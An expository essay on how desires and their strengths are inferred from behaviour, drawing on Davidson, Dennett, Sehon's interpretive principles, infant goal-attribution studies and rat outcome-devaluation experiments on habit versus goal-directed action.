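# Inferring desires and their relative strengths from behaviour

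## What it means to attribute a desire on the evidence of behaviour

People find out what others want mostly by watching what they do. A woman drives three hours to see an old friend, stays for a cup of coffee, and drives three hours home. Anyone who hears about it will conclude that she wanted to see her friend, and wanted it badly. The conclusion rests on the trip, the time and effort it took, and assumptions about what she knew. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and students of animal behaviour reason the same way about people, animals and occasionally machines, and have tried to work out when this reasoning is sound.

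It follows a pattern. She wanted a certain result, she believed that a certain action would bring it about, and so she did it. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, gave the pattern its best-known modern form, in an essay that first appeared in 1963. Someone who acts for a reason has what he calls a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind, and believes that what she is doing is an action of that kind. The attitude and the belief together rationalize the action: they show that it was a sensible thing to do, given what she wanted and believed. (In this literature the word has nothing to do with making excuses.)

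In conversation, mentioning either the belief or the desire is usually enough to explain an action. If someone says that Achilles went back to the battle because he wished to avenge Patroclus, listeners infer that he believed fighting would achieve this. The unstated half still matters, because the same six-hour drive might point to a different desire if the driver had believed that her friend was about to lend her money.

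An action also has more than one description. In an example of Davidson's, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, and without knowing it alerts a prowler. These are all descriptions of one action, but his wanting the light on explains why he flipped the switch and not why he alerted the prowler. Results that an agent did not foresee are therefore poor evidence of what he wanted.

A desire that fits an action perfectly may still not be the reason for it, so an observer who finds such a desire has found only a candidate. Davidson imagines an Oedipus who is hurrying along the road, intent on killing his father. A surly old man blocks his way, and Oedipus kills him to get past, not knowing that the man is his father. Oedipus wanted to kill his father and would not have killed the old man without that desire, but it was not his reason for striking the blow. Davidson held that the desire must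 cause the action in the right way, and he doubted that anyone could spell out in full what the right way is.

"Pro attitude" is a wide term that covers a sense of duty as well as passing fancies and cravings, such as a man's lifelong yen to drink a can of paint, even if he never thinks it worth satisfying. Suppose the driver went only because she had promised. She wanted to keep her promise in the wide sense, though she may not have wanted to go in the everyday sense. Some philosophers, including John McDowell, hold that a judgment about what is good or obligatory can move a person without any prior desire. If they are right, her behaviour shows that something moved her, but we need more evidence to show that it was a desire in the narrower sense.

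### Defining desire by what it leads to

The usual account of desire, which goes back largely to David Hume, identifies desire by its role, along with belief, in producing action. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, says the striking thing about this account is that feeling plays no part in it. The simplest definition of desire in terms of action in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) is that to desire p is to be disposed to act so as to bring p about, where p is a state of affairs, such as seeing one's friend today. The word "disposed" is needed because people want many things they do nothing to get. For example, Janet craves a yellow mango and would get one if it were less trouble, but there are none in the house and she can't face the shops.

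This simple definition wrongly counts tics as desires. A woman with a stutter has a tendency to act so as to stutter, so the definition implies that she wants to. Michael Smith has defended an improved version, on which to desire p is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring p about. This version excludes the stutter, because no belief about how to produce a stutter lies behind it. It still attributes a desire to the driver, because she would have driven to the new address if her friend had moved.

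Dennis Stampe gave a counterexample that also works against the improved version. A tennis player believes that if he serves in a certain way, he will double fault (miss both of his permitted serves and lose the point). The thought makes him nervous, and his nervousness makes him serve in exactly that way. He is disposed to do what he believes will bring about a double fault, although he very much wants to avoid one.

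Ruth Millikan and David Papineau respond by defining a desire by its function. They argue that desires have the function of producing action, whereas a belief about double faults does not have the function of producing double faults. A simpler reply relies on the word "whatever" in the definition. Someone who really wanted to lose the point could also hit the ball into the stands, which the nervous player would not do. This reply may not save the definition, because one can probably invent a player whose nerves have the same effect with every method he thinks of. But it is more useful to an observer, who can check what the player would do if he had another way of losing the point.

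Definitions by action also face the opposite complaint, that they leave things out. A person can apparently want never to have been born, or want a committee to decide in her favour regardless of what she does. Defenders may call these wishes rather than desires, but someone who looks only at actions will mostly miss them, whatever they are called.

### Wanting as a means, and wanting at the back of one's mind

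An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake, while an instrumental desire is for something as a means to something else. For example, a driver halfway through her journey wants petrol only because she wants to arrive. A person can want the same thing in both ways, as when a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would lose sleep otherwise.

An observer first sees an agent pursuing means and has to infer the end from them. In a rational agent, an instrumental desire is stronger when the end matters more and when the means seems more likely to work, which complicates inferences about strength. A half-hearted effort can therefore come from caring little about the result or from doubting the method.

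A second distinction is between occurrent desires, which are playing some part in a person's mind at the moment, and standing desires, which she has but which are idle. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, Ben wants new skates for two or three months but thinks of them only now and then. Nora notices a new tin of tea in her boyfriend's kitchen because she has a standing desire to know what tea is available to her, and she is delighted because she also has a standing desire to try new kinds. Explanations like Nora's count against the view, held by some philosophers, that only occurrent desires are real and the rest are dispositions to form them. An occurrent desire also need not determine what a person does, since someone can long for bed while making breakfast.

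So the driver may have wanted all year to see her friend. The months she stayed at home don't show that she lacked this desire, and the trip shows which desire prevailed on one Saturday.

### Interpretationism and functionalism

Interpretationism is one view of what makes it true that she wanted to see her friend. It holds that a person has a desire by virtue of the fact that the best overall account of what they do, and are disposed to do, includes that desire. The view comes mainly from Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, who argued for it in different ways.

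Davidson starts from the fact that nobody can assign desires one at a time. The drive is evidence that the woman wanted to see the friend only if she believed the friend was at home, and evidence for that belief depends on her other beliefs and preferences. An interpreter therefore has to work out her beliefs and desires together. He will look for a theory on which, by his own standards, she is consistent, believes mostly truths and wants mostly good things. This follows what philosophers call the principle of charity, which is to prefer, among accounts that fit the evidence, the one on which the agent is more reasonable. Davidson thinks the interpreter has to follow this principle, and he compares it to a rule for measuring length. If one stick is longer than a second and the second is longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third, and assigning lengths would make no sense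 without that rule. In the same way, he argues, a fair amount of coherence is part of having preferences, and it is hard to say what could convince us that a man, at a single moment, preferred a to b, b to c, and c to a.

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) begins with a method of predicting behaviour, which he calls the "intentional strategy". We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and purpose, then what it ought to want, and predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. The desires we attribute begin with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and extend to whatever the agent believes to be good for it or a good means to its other ends. Bizarre or self-destructive desires need a special explanation. Attributing very specific desires generally requires speech, since no amount of silent watching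 would lead anyone to attribute a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette with half a bottle of white Burgundy.

He then goes much further, claiming that to be a believer is just to be a system whose behaviour the strategy reliably predicts, and that to have a particular belief is just for the most predictive interpretation to include it. He states this for belief, but the strategy assigns desires along with beliefs.

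This standard looks far too easy to meet, and Dennett raises the worry himself. Suppose the lectern he is speaking from believes that it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to remain there. These attributions correctly predict that it will stay put, but everybody knew that already and chose the belief and the desire to fit. Hardly anyone could predict a chess computer's moves from its wiring, however, while a player who assumes that it wants to keep its rook can rule out most of the legal ones. Dennett is willing to count even a thermostat as a very minimal believer, with a handful of beliefs so lacking in content that the same device could just as well be regulating the water in a tank. Many readers will disagree with him about the thermostat, but they can still accept from the lectern example that a proposed desire should help to predict something one did not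 know before proposing it.

In Dennett's view, whether someone has a desire is still an objective matter. He imagines Martians who can calculate every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as the broker orders 500 shares of General Motors. If they don't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, they have missed a real pattern in the world.

The main rival to interpretationism is functionalism, which takes a desire to be an inner state with a certain causal role. Together with beliefs it causes action, and it typically also causes pleasure when its object seems to have come about. Interpretationists instead treat a desire as a state of the whole creature, which it has because of how it behaves. The two views agree about ordinary cases but can differ about unusual ones. Byrne's *Interpretivism* discusses an example from Christopher Peacocke, in which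 a human body has no brain and a computer on Mars controls its limbs, using an enormous stored list of what a typical person would do in each circumstance. Peacocke thinks this body has no beliefs or desires. A functionalist can explain why, if nothing in such a list plays the separate causal roles of desire and belief. An interpretationist who goes by behaviour alone has to disagree. Byrne is less sure that Peacocke is right, and adds that an interpretationist could also take into account how the behaviour is produced, in which case the view is no longer a form of behaviourism.

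Dennett allows that there may be inner states that match the desires. He thinks it is beyond serious doubt that talk of beliefs and desires captures a pattern in people's behaviour, but he regards the existence of a similar pattern inside the brain as a promising hypothesis that could turn out false.

Davidson is harder to classify, since he also argued that reasons are causes, and many psychologists cite him for the view that beliefs are parts of an inner mechanism. But Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, shows that Davidson took attitudes to be dispositions. He held that an action's cause, strictly speaking, is an event closely tied to an attitude, such as noticing something or changing one's mind. Curry himself returns to Gilbert Ryle's view that to attribute a belief is to fit an act into a pattern of living.

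### Method and theory

The claim that behaviour is our evidence for desires is easily confused with the claim that having a desire consists in its fitting the behaviour. The first is about method, and the second is a theory of what desires are. Davidson held both. He called action the best evidence of desire, though not the only evidence, and he thought coherence partly constitutive of desire. But someone can accept the first claim without the second, just as a doctor can diagnose an infection from a rash without thinking that the rash is the infection.

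Petersson (2000), in *Belief & Desire*, thinks of desires as real inner driving forces. He offers a small bet that at least half of people without philosophical training would roughly agree, though he admits that his sample is his children, friends and undergraduates. Yet he would test the gossip that a man married for money exactly as an interpretationist would, by looking at what else the man does, and in particular at whether he divorces his wife on finding out that she is broke.

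The theoretical question is how the other facts about a man determine his beliefs and desires. Byrne quotes David Lewis, who was asking "how do the facts determine these facts?" and not how anyone could find them out. More recently, the philosopher Williams has asked what more basic facts make it the case that someone has a desire of a given strength, and has argued that pleasures and pains are among them.

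There are decent reasons to doubt the interpretationist answer. Galen Strawson conceives of creatures that cannot act at all but are pleased or displeased by how things go, and it seems natural to say that they want things. Byrne describes a walker who glimpses a rabbit, gives no sign of it, and forgets it before the walk is over. The walker certainly believed that there was a rabbit, and a passing desire could also leave no trace in behaviour. An interpretationist may answer that the walker was disposed to show his belief, since he would have spoken up if he had met a rabbit hunter. Byrne replies that an interpreter who knew all such facts would no longer resemble any real observer, who cannot learn them from what people actually do. He regards his objections, taken together, as conclusive. Mölder, however, defends a version of interpretationism in *Mind Re-ascribed* that does not use an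 ideal interpreter.

These cases are a much weaker objection to the method, which can miss some desires and still be useful, though they do show that it is fallible. Byrne also describes a man who looks at a cup, says that it is there and reaches for it, but is convinced that it is a trick and is playing along. Further observation might reveal this. Someone who accepts all of this and rejects interpretationism can keep most of the reasoning from behaviour to desire unchanged. The theory matters mainly when two accounts of a person fit everything she does equally well, because an interpretationist can then say that there is no further fact about which is right.

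An observer first tests whether a proposed goal makes sense of what the agent did, then rules out reflex and habit. The philosopher Scott Sehon has stated principles for the first test. Next she works out which of the remaining goals the agent acted on, and separates what it wants from what it believes. She can then ask which of two desires is stronger, which raises the questions of what "stronger" means and whether people always do what they most want. Finally, she can try to measure how much stronger one desire is, using the price the agent will pay, gambles, or how often and how fast it chooses.

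## Testing whether a proposed goal makes sense of what was done

Suppose a ten-year-old girl called Josephine runs upstairs, and someone says that she did it to get her shoes. An observer needs some way of telling whether this is a good suggestion. Sehon, in *Teleology and Degrees of Freedom*, sets out a test. A theory of an agent must first fit the observations. This excludes very little, since plenty of mad theories fit them too, so he adds two principles for choosing among the theories that do:

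- S, for simplicity: of two theories, it is unreasonable to believe the one that leaves significantly more mysteries.
- R, for rationality: of two theories about an agent, it is unreasonable to believe the one that makes the agent significantly less rational.

S applies to theories about anything. Bertrand Russell imagined that the universe came into existence five minutes ago with everything already in place. No observation contradicts this theory, but if it were true, it would be an enormous coincidence that everything looks so much older.

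R applies only to agents, and it has two parts:

- R1: agents act in ways that suit their goals.
- R2: agents have goals that are of some value.

Sehon judges both from the agent's own position, including her circumstances, what she can know, and her other beliefs and desires. A driver who takes the wrong road because his map is outdated still satisfies R1.

The principles are comparative. Under R, an observer shouldn't interpret people as less rational than the evidence requires, but needn't assume that they are rational. Unlike Davidson, Sehon believes that explaining an action by its goal does not give its cause, but an observer can use the test without settling that dispute.

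### Josephine on the stairs

In Sehon's example, a friend has asked Josephine out to play. She is running outside when her father tells her to wait, because she needs shoes and they are upstairs. She goes upstairs. The proposed goal of getting her shoes passes R1, because going upstairs is a good way to get shoes that are there. It also passes R2, because the shoes are worth getting if she needs them to play outside. The goal also fits what we would expect her to do in slightly different circumstances. If she had thought the shoes were in the kitchen, she would have gone there, and if she had thought she was already wearing them, she would have gone straight outside.

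Then she comes back down with no shoes, carrying a favourite toy. When her father reminds her about the shoes, she says she didn't hear him. The observer now concludes that she went up for the toy instead. The observer is applying the same principles as before, but to more evidence. If she never heard her father, she had no particular reason to think about shoes, and a child on her way out to play has an obvious use for a toy.

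S rules out the explanation that Josephine did fetch her shoes and they magically turned into a toy on the way down. This explanation would preserve the first theory, fit everything the observer saw, and make Josephine's behaviour perfectly sensible, but it leaves an extraordinary event unexplained.

S does not count against two other rival theories, that Josephine went upstairs to get to France or that she did so to become Pope, because neither requires magic. Both fail R1, because climbing a domestic staircase is a hopeless way to pursue either goal. R2 is a less obvious objection, since a child might well like to see France and a few might like to be Pope. A defender of the first theory can reply that Josephine believed the stairs led to France. Her action would then suit her goal, given her belief, but that belief would be wildly irrational for a girl who climbs those stairs every day.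 The reply only moves the irrationality from her action to her belief, so R as a whole still counts against the theory.

None of these rivals fails on R2 alone, but another of Sehon's examples does. Suppose a rock's only desire is to follow the laws of physics. Everything it does suits that goal. Sehon objects that it isn't clear why following the laws of physics would be of value to a rock, or to anything else, and he adds that an agent needs a complex set of goals, "a life". Dennett, however, rejected the idea that a lectern wants to stay where it is because the supposed desire predicts nothing new. Both objections usually apply to an invented desire that fits every possible movement, since it has no value to its owner and doesn't help an observer predict anything.

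### Why the actual circumstances are not enough

Someone tells an embarrassing story about Sehon, and he blushes. Blushing normally doesn't help him get anything he wants, so there is no goal to propose. But suppose the company finds modesty charming and he wants them to like him. The theory that he blushed to charm them would then pass R1 and R2. It would still be false, because he would have blushed even if they despised blushing, or if he hadn't cared what anyone thought. An observer who considers only what happened can't distinguish an action done for a purpose from a bodily event that happened to be convenient. The observer also has to ask what the agent would have done if the behaviour had not served that purpose.

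In his 2005 book, Sehon turned this idea into two conditions, which he used to respond to Davidson's challenge to say which of two reasons an agent acted on. In a review of the book, also titled *Teleological Realism*, Walden explains the conditions with the example of Telemachus, who travelled to Sparta to find his father Odysseus. Other things being equal, Telemachus would not have gone to Sparta if finding his father had not been his goal. If finding his father had required going to Troy instead, he would have gone there.

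Walden accepts the first condition but doubts the second. He says we wanted to know why Telemachus went to Sparta, and it doesn't help to be told that he would have gone anywhere. That may be a fair objection to the second condition as part of what the explanation means, but it is less persuasive as an objection to using the condition as a test, because the condition gives the observer something to look for. If Telemachus had heard that Odysseus was at Troy and sailed for Sparta anyway, we would start to wonder whether he had another reason for going there. The condition does need limits, since someone who wants to find a pair of shoes won't do just anything to find them.

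### Charity as a working rule

Sehon bases R loosely on Davidson's principle of charity. Davidson thought that interpretation could not begin without charity, and the theory about France shows why. Any action will fit any desire if the interpreter is free to attribute a suitable belief. Watching for longer doesn't help by itself. If Josephine comes down again and has not reached France, perhaps she believes that the route is closed on Tuesdays. If an interpreter can keep adjusting both the beliefs and the desires, no observation will force him to give anything up.

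The problem is worse with a stranger whose language nobody has yet translated, a case that W. V. Quine made famous. To know what the stranger means by a sentence, we need to know what he believes when he utters it, but to know what he believes, it helps to know what his sentences mean. Charity lets the interpreter begin by assuming that the stranger is mostly right and wants what people generally want. Davidson's examples of such wants include warmth, love, security and success (Grüne-Yanoff 2008, *Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative*). Given those assumptions, a strange remark or action can count as evidence of a particular meaning, belief or desire.

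Charity permits the interpreter to attribute mistakes that a reasonable person could make. Davidson considers a man who looks at a ketch (a kind of two-masted sailing boat) and takes it for a yawl, which has its smaller mast in a different position. A reasonable person could make this mistake if his eyesight were failing, if someone had disguised the boat, or if a usually reliable friend had taught him the two words the wrong way round.

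As a working rule, charity means that an observer starts by assuming ordinary goals and true beliefs, revises these assumptions when the behaviour requires it, and attributes mistakes he can explain in preference to ones he can't. This is weaker than Davidson's claim that interpretation would be impossible without charity, and an observer can follow the rule without accepting or rejecting that claim.

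### Infants and the barrier

People seem to use something like R1 before they can talk. György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues tested this with cartoons of moving balls. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) reported the first study. Twelve-month-olds repeatedly watched a small ball approach a large one by jumping over a rectangular barrier between them. Once the infants were used to this, the experimenters removed the barrier and showed them two endings. In one, the small ball jumped as before, although nothing was in its way. In the other, it went straight to the large ball, which it had never done before.

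The infants looked longer at the jump, even though the straight path was new to them and infants tend to look longer at what is new. The researchers concluded that the infants had taken the large ball to be the small ball's goal, expected the small ball to get there efficiently, and were surprised by the needless jump. Other infants first saw the same jump with the rectangle behind the small ball, where it blocked nothing. They then looked at the two endings for about the same time.

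The original cartoon had cues that could make the balls seem alive, such as swelling and shrinking in turn as if greeting each other. In a later version the experimenters removed these cues, so an infant could not tell whether somebody had thrown the small ball. Csibra (2003) reports in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* that infants showed the same preference at nine and twelve months. Six-month-olds did not show it in that study, although Csibra later found it at six and a half months with a box that varied its detours.

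Results from younger infants are less consistent. Liu et al. (2019) showed three-month-olds a person reaching for an object, sometimes by a needlessly long path. The infants looked longer at the inefficient reach if the person changed the object's state when she touched it, but showed no strong preference if she only picked it up and moved it.

Another kind of experiment does not rely on looking times. When fourteen-month-olds see an adult switch on a light by touching it with her head, most copy her a week later. Gergely and his colleagues repeated this with an adult who was holding a blanket around her shoulders with both hands, and only a minority of the infants used their heads. Csibra's explanation is that the infants, unlike the adult, had their hands free, so they could aim for the same result by an easier method.

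*Teleological Stance*, a student thesis (Wik, 2021), pooled results from 15 papers on infants' expectation that agents will act efficiently, covering 1,020 infants between three and fifteen months old. The average effect was modest, at 0.43 of a standard deviation. There was no reliable effect in the control conditions, where the agent had been inefficient from the start. Wik also found signs of publication bias, so studies with weak results may be missing from journals.

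In *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (2024), Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues pooled 76 studies with 1,899 infants and found that infants looked longer at unexpected events by 0.29 of a standard deviation. This figure covers expectations about falling objects as well as about agents, so it is not an estimate for the barrier experiment. They also found that infants' responses to unexpected events and to visually new ones depend on different factors, which makes it harder to dismiss the first as a by-product of the second. One method detected publication bias and another did not.

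These are collections of mostly small studies, and there seems to have been no large direct replication of the barrier experiment. An attempt to replicate a related finding in several laboratories failed. An earlier study had suggested that eleven-month-olds look ahead to the object a hand usually grasps, even after that object has swapped places with another. *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions* (2019) reports that they instead look ahead along the hand's usual path. This tests what infants predict before an action is complete, whereas the barrier experiment measures how they react to seeing a completed one, which they may be able to do at a younger age. Still, the failed replication is a reason not to credit infants with a general grasp of goals.

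The control condition can also be interpreted in more than one way. Infants who had seen the ball jump for no reason may have concluded that it had no goal. Liu and Spelke (2016) point out that the infants may instead have stopped making predictions about an agent that seemed irrational, or found the task harder.

If the results hold up, they support only part of R1. R1 takes account of what the agent knows, whereas Csibra argues that infants can relate an action, its surroundings and its end state without attributing any beliefs or desires. Infants may expect the ball to take the shortest path there is, rather than the shortest path it knows about. The experimenters did not test R2, because they did not examine whether the infants saw any good in the small ball's goal of being next to the large ball.

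### Goals with nothing good about them

Elizabeth Anscombe gave the best-known argument for something like R2 in her book *Intention* (1957). She argues that we need to know what seems desirable to a person about a thing before we can understand him as wanting it. She invites philosophers who suppose that a person could want anything at all to go up to someone and say "I want a saucer of mud". The listener will ask what for. If the speaker answers that it isn't for anything, he just wants it, the listener will probably decide that this is a philosopher's example and lose interest. A listener who took him seriously would keep trying to find out what seemed desirable about the mud. It might be a symbol of something, it might give him some pleasure, or he might want something to call his own. Any of these answers would make the desire intelligible.

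An example in Warren Quinn's essay *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993) is a problem for R2. Quinn describes a man who is disposed to turn on any radio that he sees is off. The man doesn't do this to hear music or the news, to avoid silence, or for any further purpose. Quinn used the case to argue that a mere disposition to bring something about gives a person no reason to do it, however reliably he acts on it.

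This man poses a difficulty for an observer because he does very well on the other tests. We can suppose that he presses the button on one radio and turns the knob on another, crosses the room if he has to, and looks for the plug if nothing happens. He would act differently if that were needed to get the radio on. An observer who assumed that he wanted radios to be on would predict his behaviour perfectly, yet no one can see any value in that goal. So either he wants something worthless, and R2 is false, or his flexible and persistent activity has no goal.

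The best defence of R2 begins with Sehon's remark that satisfying an urge is typically an intelligible goal. If a silent radio bothers the man in the way that an itch does, turning it on brings him relief, and relief is worth having. But a defender of R2 can say of any behaviour that the person had an urge to do it, and then R2 excludes nothing. To prevent this, the observer should want some sign of the urge apart from the behaviour it is meant to explain. For example, the man might become restless when someone keeps him away from a radio, rather than walking away perfectly content.

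Quinn can stipulate that the man feels no restlessness and no relief. It then seems more natural to say that he has a very odd desire than that he has no goal, given how well the desire predicts what he does. Davidson's broad sense of "pro attitude", which included a yen to drink paint, would allow this. So R2 is probably too strong as a requirement on every goal, but it is still a good presumption. An observer who sees someone carrying a saucer of mud across a garden should consider potting plants, children's games and face masks before concluding that the person just wants mud. R allows for this presumption because it is comparative, and a worthless goal can still win if every better one has failed.

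### Explaining people who reason badly

Grüne-Yanoff objects to R as a whole. He accepts that we explain actions by beliefs and desires, but denies that we have to present people as reasoning well when we do. He gives three explanations that seem to succeed even though they don't present people that way.

One example comes from an experiment by Peter Wason and Diana Shapiro. People saw four cards showing A, B, 2 and 3, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They were asked which cards they would need to turn over to check the rule that a card with an A has an even number on the back. The right answer is the A and the 3, since an A on the back of the 3 would break the rule. Most people chose only the A. Grüne-Yanoff's explanation is that they reason from "if A, then even" and "A" to "even", but neglect to reason from "not even" to "not A". He attributes a defective way of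 reasoning to them and offers no excuse for it.

His next case is a wishful thinker. She believes that if one thing is true, so is a second. Because she strongly dislikes the second, she denies the first, even when she has just seen it for herself.

The last case is from southern Germany in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, where the share of mothers who never breastfed differed by up to 30 per cent between neighbouring regions, and infant deaths differed in proportion. Grüne-Yanoff attributes this to most mothers copying the mothers around them without thinking about it, although they could presumably have noticed that more children survived elsewhere.

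Grüne-Yanoff proposes a weaker requirement in place of R. An explanation has to make the agent's intention intelligible by giving a rule that leads to it from the beliefs and desires we attribute to her. The rule must be general, because one that works for only a single occasion explains nothing. It must also rule some things out, because a theory that fits whatever an agent might do doesn't explain what she did. A rule can meet both conditions and still be a bad way to reason. He adds that no norm of rationality ranks one bad way of reasoning above another. When we prefer to describe someone as making the same mistake every time rather than reasoning at random, it is because that description explains more, not because it is more flattering.

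He also answers Davidson's comparison with measuring length, which holds that preferences must be consistent just as lengths must. Thomas Schwartz worked out how choices could depend systematically on preferences that go round in a circle. If they can, an observer could explain someone's choices by attributing circular preferences to her, so consistency is not a condition of having preferences.

A defender of R can reasonably reply that the people in the three cases are less irrational than they look. We can spot the mistake in the card task only because we assume that people understood the instructions, wanted to get the answer right, and believed that turning a card over would show them the back. The wishful thinker's denials make sense once we know what she is afraid of. Copying one's neighbours is often sensible for people who know little about the subject. Grüne-Yanoff replies that the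 mothers had evidence against the custom, but he only presumes that they did, and he mentions one newcomer from the north whose neighbours condemned and threatened her for breastfeeding. R forbids us to interpret people as less rational than an equally good theory would, and nobody has offered a theory of these cases that fits as well and makes the people more rational.

Grüne-Yanoff's weaker requirement also lets in too much. It allows the rule that anyone who wants to become Pope forms the intention to climb the nearest stairs. This rule is general, leads from a desire to an intention, and doesn't allow everything to follow. By his standard it should make Josephine's trip upstairs intelligible, but nobody would accept that explanation. He can say that the rule is implausible, and that we would find this out by watching people who want to be Pope. That seems right, but then we are using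 our knowledge of how people generally think to rule out the Pope theory, and a large part of that knowledge is that they generally choose means that have some chance of working.

The two sides give an observer nearly the same advice. Grüne-Yanoff agrees that it may be good practice to start from the hypothesis that an agent is rational and shares most of our beliefs and desires, and to drop it if the evidence goes the other way. But Davidson holds that anything that fell far short of R would have no beliefs and desires to discover, whereas Grüne-Yanoff treats R as a first guess of the sort that every science makes. That guess has a long record of success with human beings, but its success would have to be established separately for creatures very unlike us.

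### Reasons without a further goal

The test assumes that every action has a goal, which Stoutland disputes in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*. When a friend waves at him from across the street, he waves back because the friend waved. He is responding to something that has already happened, not trying to achieve anything. Similarly, he comforts a child who has fallen off her bicycle because she needs comforting, and swims in the morning just because he enjoys it. One could redescribe all of these actions as means to ends, but he says this would distort them.

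He also accuses Sehon of confusing a description of an action with an explanation of it. When we say "He was waving", we describe what the man meant to do by moving his arm, but we don't explain why he was waving. The man might have had a goal, such as stopping a taxi, or he might have waved because his friend had waved first.

Sehon's paper suggests a reply to Stoutland, though Sehon doesn't direct it at him. In one of his examples, a boy called Hayden shucks corn because his father told him to, which Sehon restates as shucking corn in order to fulfil his father's request. By the same method, Stoutland waved in order to return his friend's greeting. Whether this is the distortion Stoutland complained of depends on what he would have done in other circumstances. If his arms had been full of shopping, he would probably have nodded or called out. If a hug had not calmed the child, he would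 have tried talking to her, and he would have stopped once she was happily back on her bicycle. Behaviour that changes as needed to reach a result, and ends once it has reached it, has a goal in the sense that an observer needs. That goal can be the friendly act itself, just as an intrinsic desire needs no further object.

Stoutland is still right that the goal may be the less informative half of the explanation. He discusses Jonathan Dancy's example of a man who acts as he does because a woman lied to him. We could work out exactly what the man was trying to do to her and still not know why until we learned about the lie. An observer who asks only what an action was meant to bring about will miss reasons of this kind, but can avoid this by also asking what had just happened to the agent.

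## Ruling out reflex and habit

Behaviour can fit a goal perfectly even though the agent isn't pursuing it, as when someone's blush happens to charm the people around them. Reflexes are easy to recognise, since an eye blinks at a puff of air whether or not blinking does any good. Habits are harder to recognise because they often begin as purposeful actions. Suppose a man who has moved house turns into his old street on the way home from work. Before he moved, any observer would have said he took that turn to get home. His mistake raises the question of whether that was still his reason by the time he moved.

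Goal-directed behaviour would change if it no longer served its goal. Psychologists test for this by making an animal's behaviour stop serving its goal and seeing whether the behaviour changes. The standard method is outcome devaluation.

### The devaluation test

In the test, experimenters first train an animal to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, they make the food unattractive, either by letting the animal eat its fill or by making it ill with a lithium chloride injection after it eats some. Finally, they return the animal to the lever and count its presses, without delivering any food.

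An animal that was pressing the lever to get the food should now press less, while an animal pressing out of habit should continue. This is because a habit is usually understood as a link, strengthened by past rewards, between a situation and a response, so the sight of the lever triggers the pressing whether or not the animal still wants the food.

The second stage has to happen away from the lever because an animal that fell ill while pressing might come to dislike pressing itself. The last stage has to happen without food because the nasty taste could weaken even a pure habit if each press still brought the food. *Stimulus control of habits* (2023) reports a habit that testing only with food would have missed. Rats that had fallen ill after eating sucrose pellets pressed as much as healthy rats while no pellets came, but less than healthy rats once pellets came again.

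Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, added another safeguard, because illness might make a rat press less simply by leaving it wary or unwell. Their hungry rats received two foods, one that they earned by pressing and one that came regardless of what they did. The experimental group then acquired an aversion to the earned food, and the control group acquired one to the free food. In a test without food, the experimental group pressed less. The result was the same whether the rats had received the two foods on separate days, as in the first experiment, or alternately within each session, as in the second. Further tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a weaker aversion could not explain why the control rats pressed more.

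The experimental rats' pressing therefore depended on how much they currently wanted the food, and on something they had learned about how to get it. Another experiment, by Robert Rescorla, gives better evidence that rats learn which action produces which food. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes how he trained hungry rats to press a lever and to pull a chain. One action earned food pellets and the other earned sugar solution. After he paired one reward with illness, the rats did less of the action that had produced it, whereas a general dislike of the box would have reduced both actions.

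These two conditions correspond roughly to the desire and the belief in Davidson's pattern. They need not involve anything as sophisticated as human desires and beliefs. A rat could meet both without consciously wanting anything or knowing why its action makes sense. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, points out that people also often act without knowing why their action makes sense. Someone who sees that the last bus is about to leave and starts running is certainly running to catch the bus, but she may be unable to say whether she is trying to reach it before it leaves or hoping that the driver will see her and wait.

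Another of Butterfill's examples shows that behaviour can meet one of the two conditions without meeting the other. Tom overtakes recklessly to impress his passenger, although he knows that bad driving won't impress her. He would presumably slow down if he stopped caring what she thought, so his driving depends on what he wants, but it doesn't depend on his view of what will work. An observer who treated all behaviour that fails the second condition as habit would misread Tom, because he is acting for a purpose, even though he is doing so irrationally.

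### Long training

Adams later found that practice changes the result. In experiments published in 1982, rats that had earned 100 rewards by pressing a lever pressed less after the food had made them ill, but rats that had earned 500 did not. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) cites a long series of replications. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* (2021) reports a similar pattern in mice. After short training, they pressed less on the lever whose reward had lost its value, but after extended training their pressing did not reliably drop.

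Dickinson proposed in 1985 that a well-practised animal acts out of habit because it no longer experiences the connection between what it does and what it gets. A rat that presses a lever at the same rate every day never finds out what happens when it presses less. In support, he noted that even brief training can produce habits if pressing faster earns hardly any more food, so the amount of practice may not be what matters.

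His proposal helps explain an otherwise awkward result. Rats in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* pressed a lever for alcohol, on a schedule that tied the number of rewards closely to the number of presses. On average, they still pressed less if they had just been drinking, both after 50 sessions and after at least 100. Some rats became more sensitive to the alcohol's value, some became less sensitive, and some stayed about the same.

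Habits can also form quickly. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017), the lever slid into the box at the start of each trial. Rats working for sugar solution were sensitive to its value after one session but lost that sensitivity within a few more sessions. A conspicuous start signal may therefore encourage habits, whatever the amount of practice.

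The effect of long training has replicated less consistently in people. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who had trained for three days kept pressing a button for a snack just after eating their fill of it, while people who had trained for one day pressed less. But in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which longer training did not make people's responses habitual.

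An experiment by Klossek and colleagues (2011) provides some support for Dickinson's explanation. Young children performed actions to see cartoon clips. During training, some could choose between two actions and others had only one available at a time, though both groups practised each action equally often. The experimenters then showed the children one of the clips until they tired of it. Children who had been able to choose now preferred the action that produced the other clip, but the rest used both actions equally.

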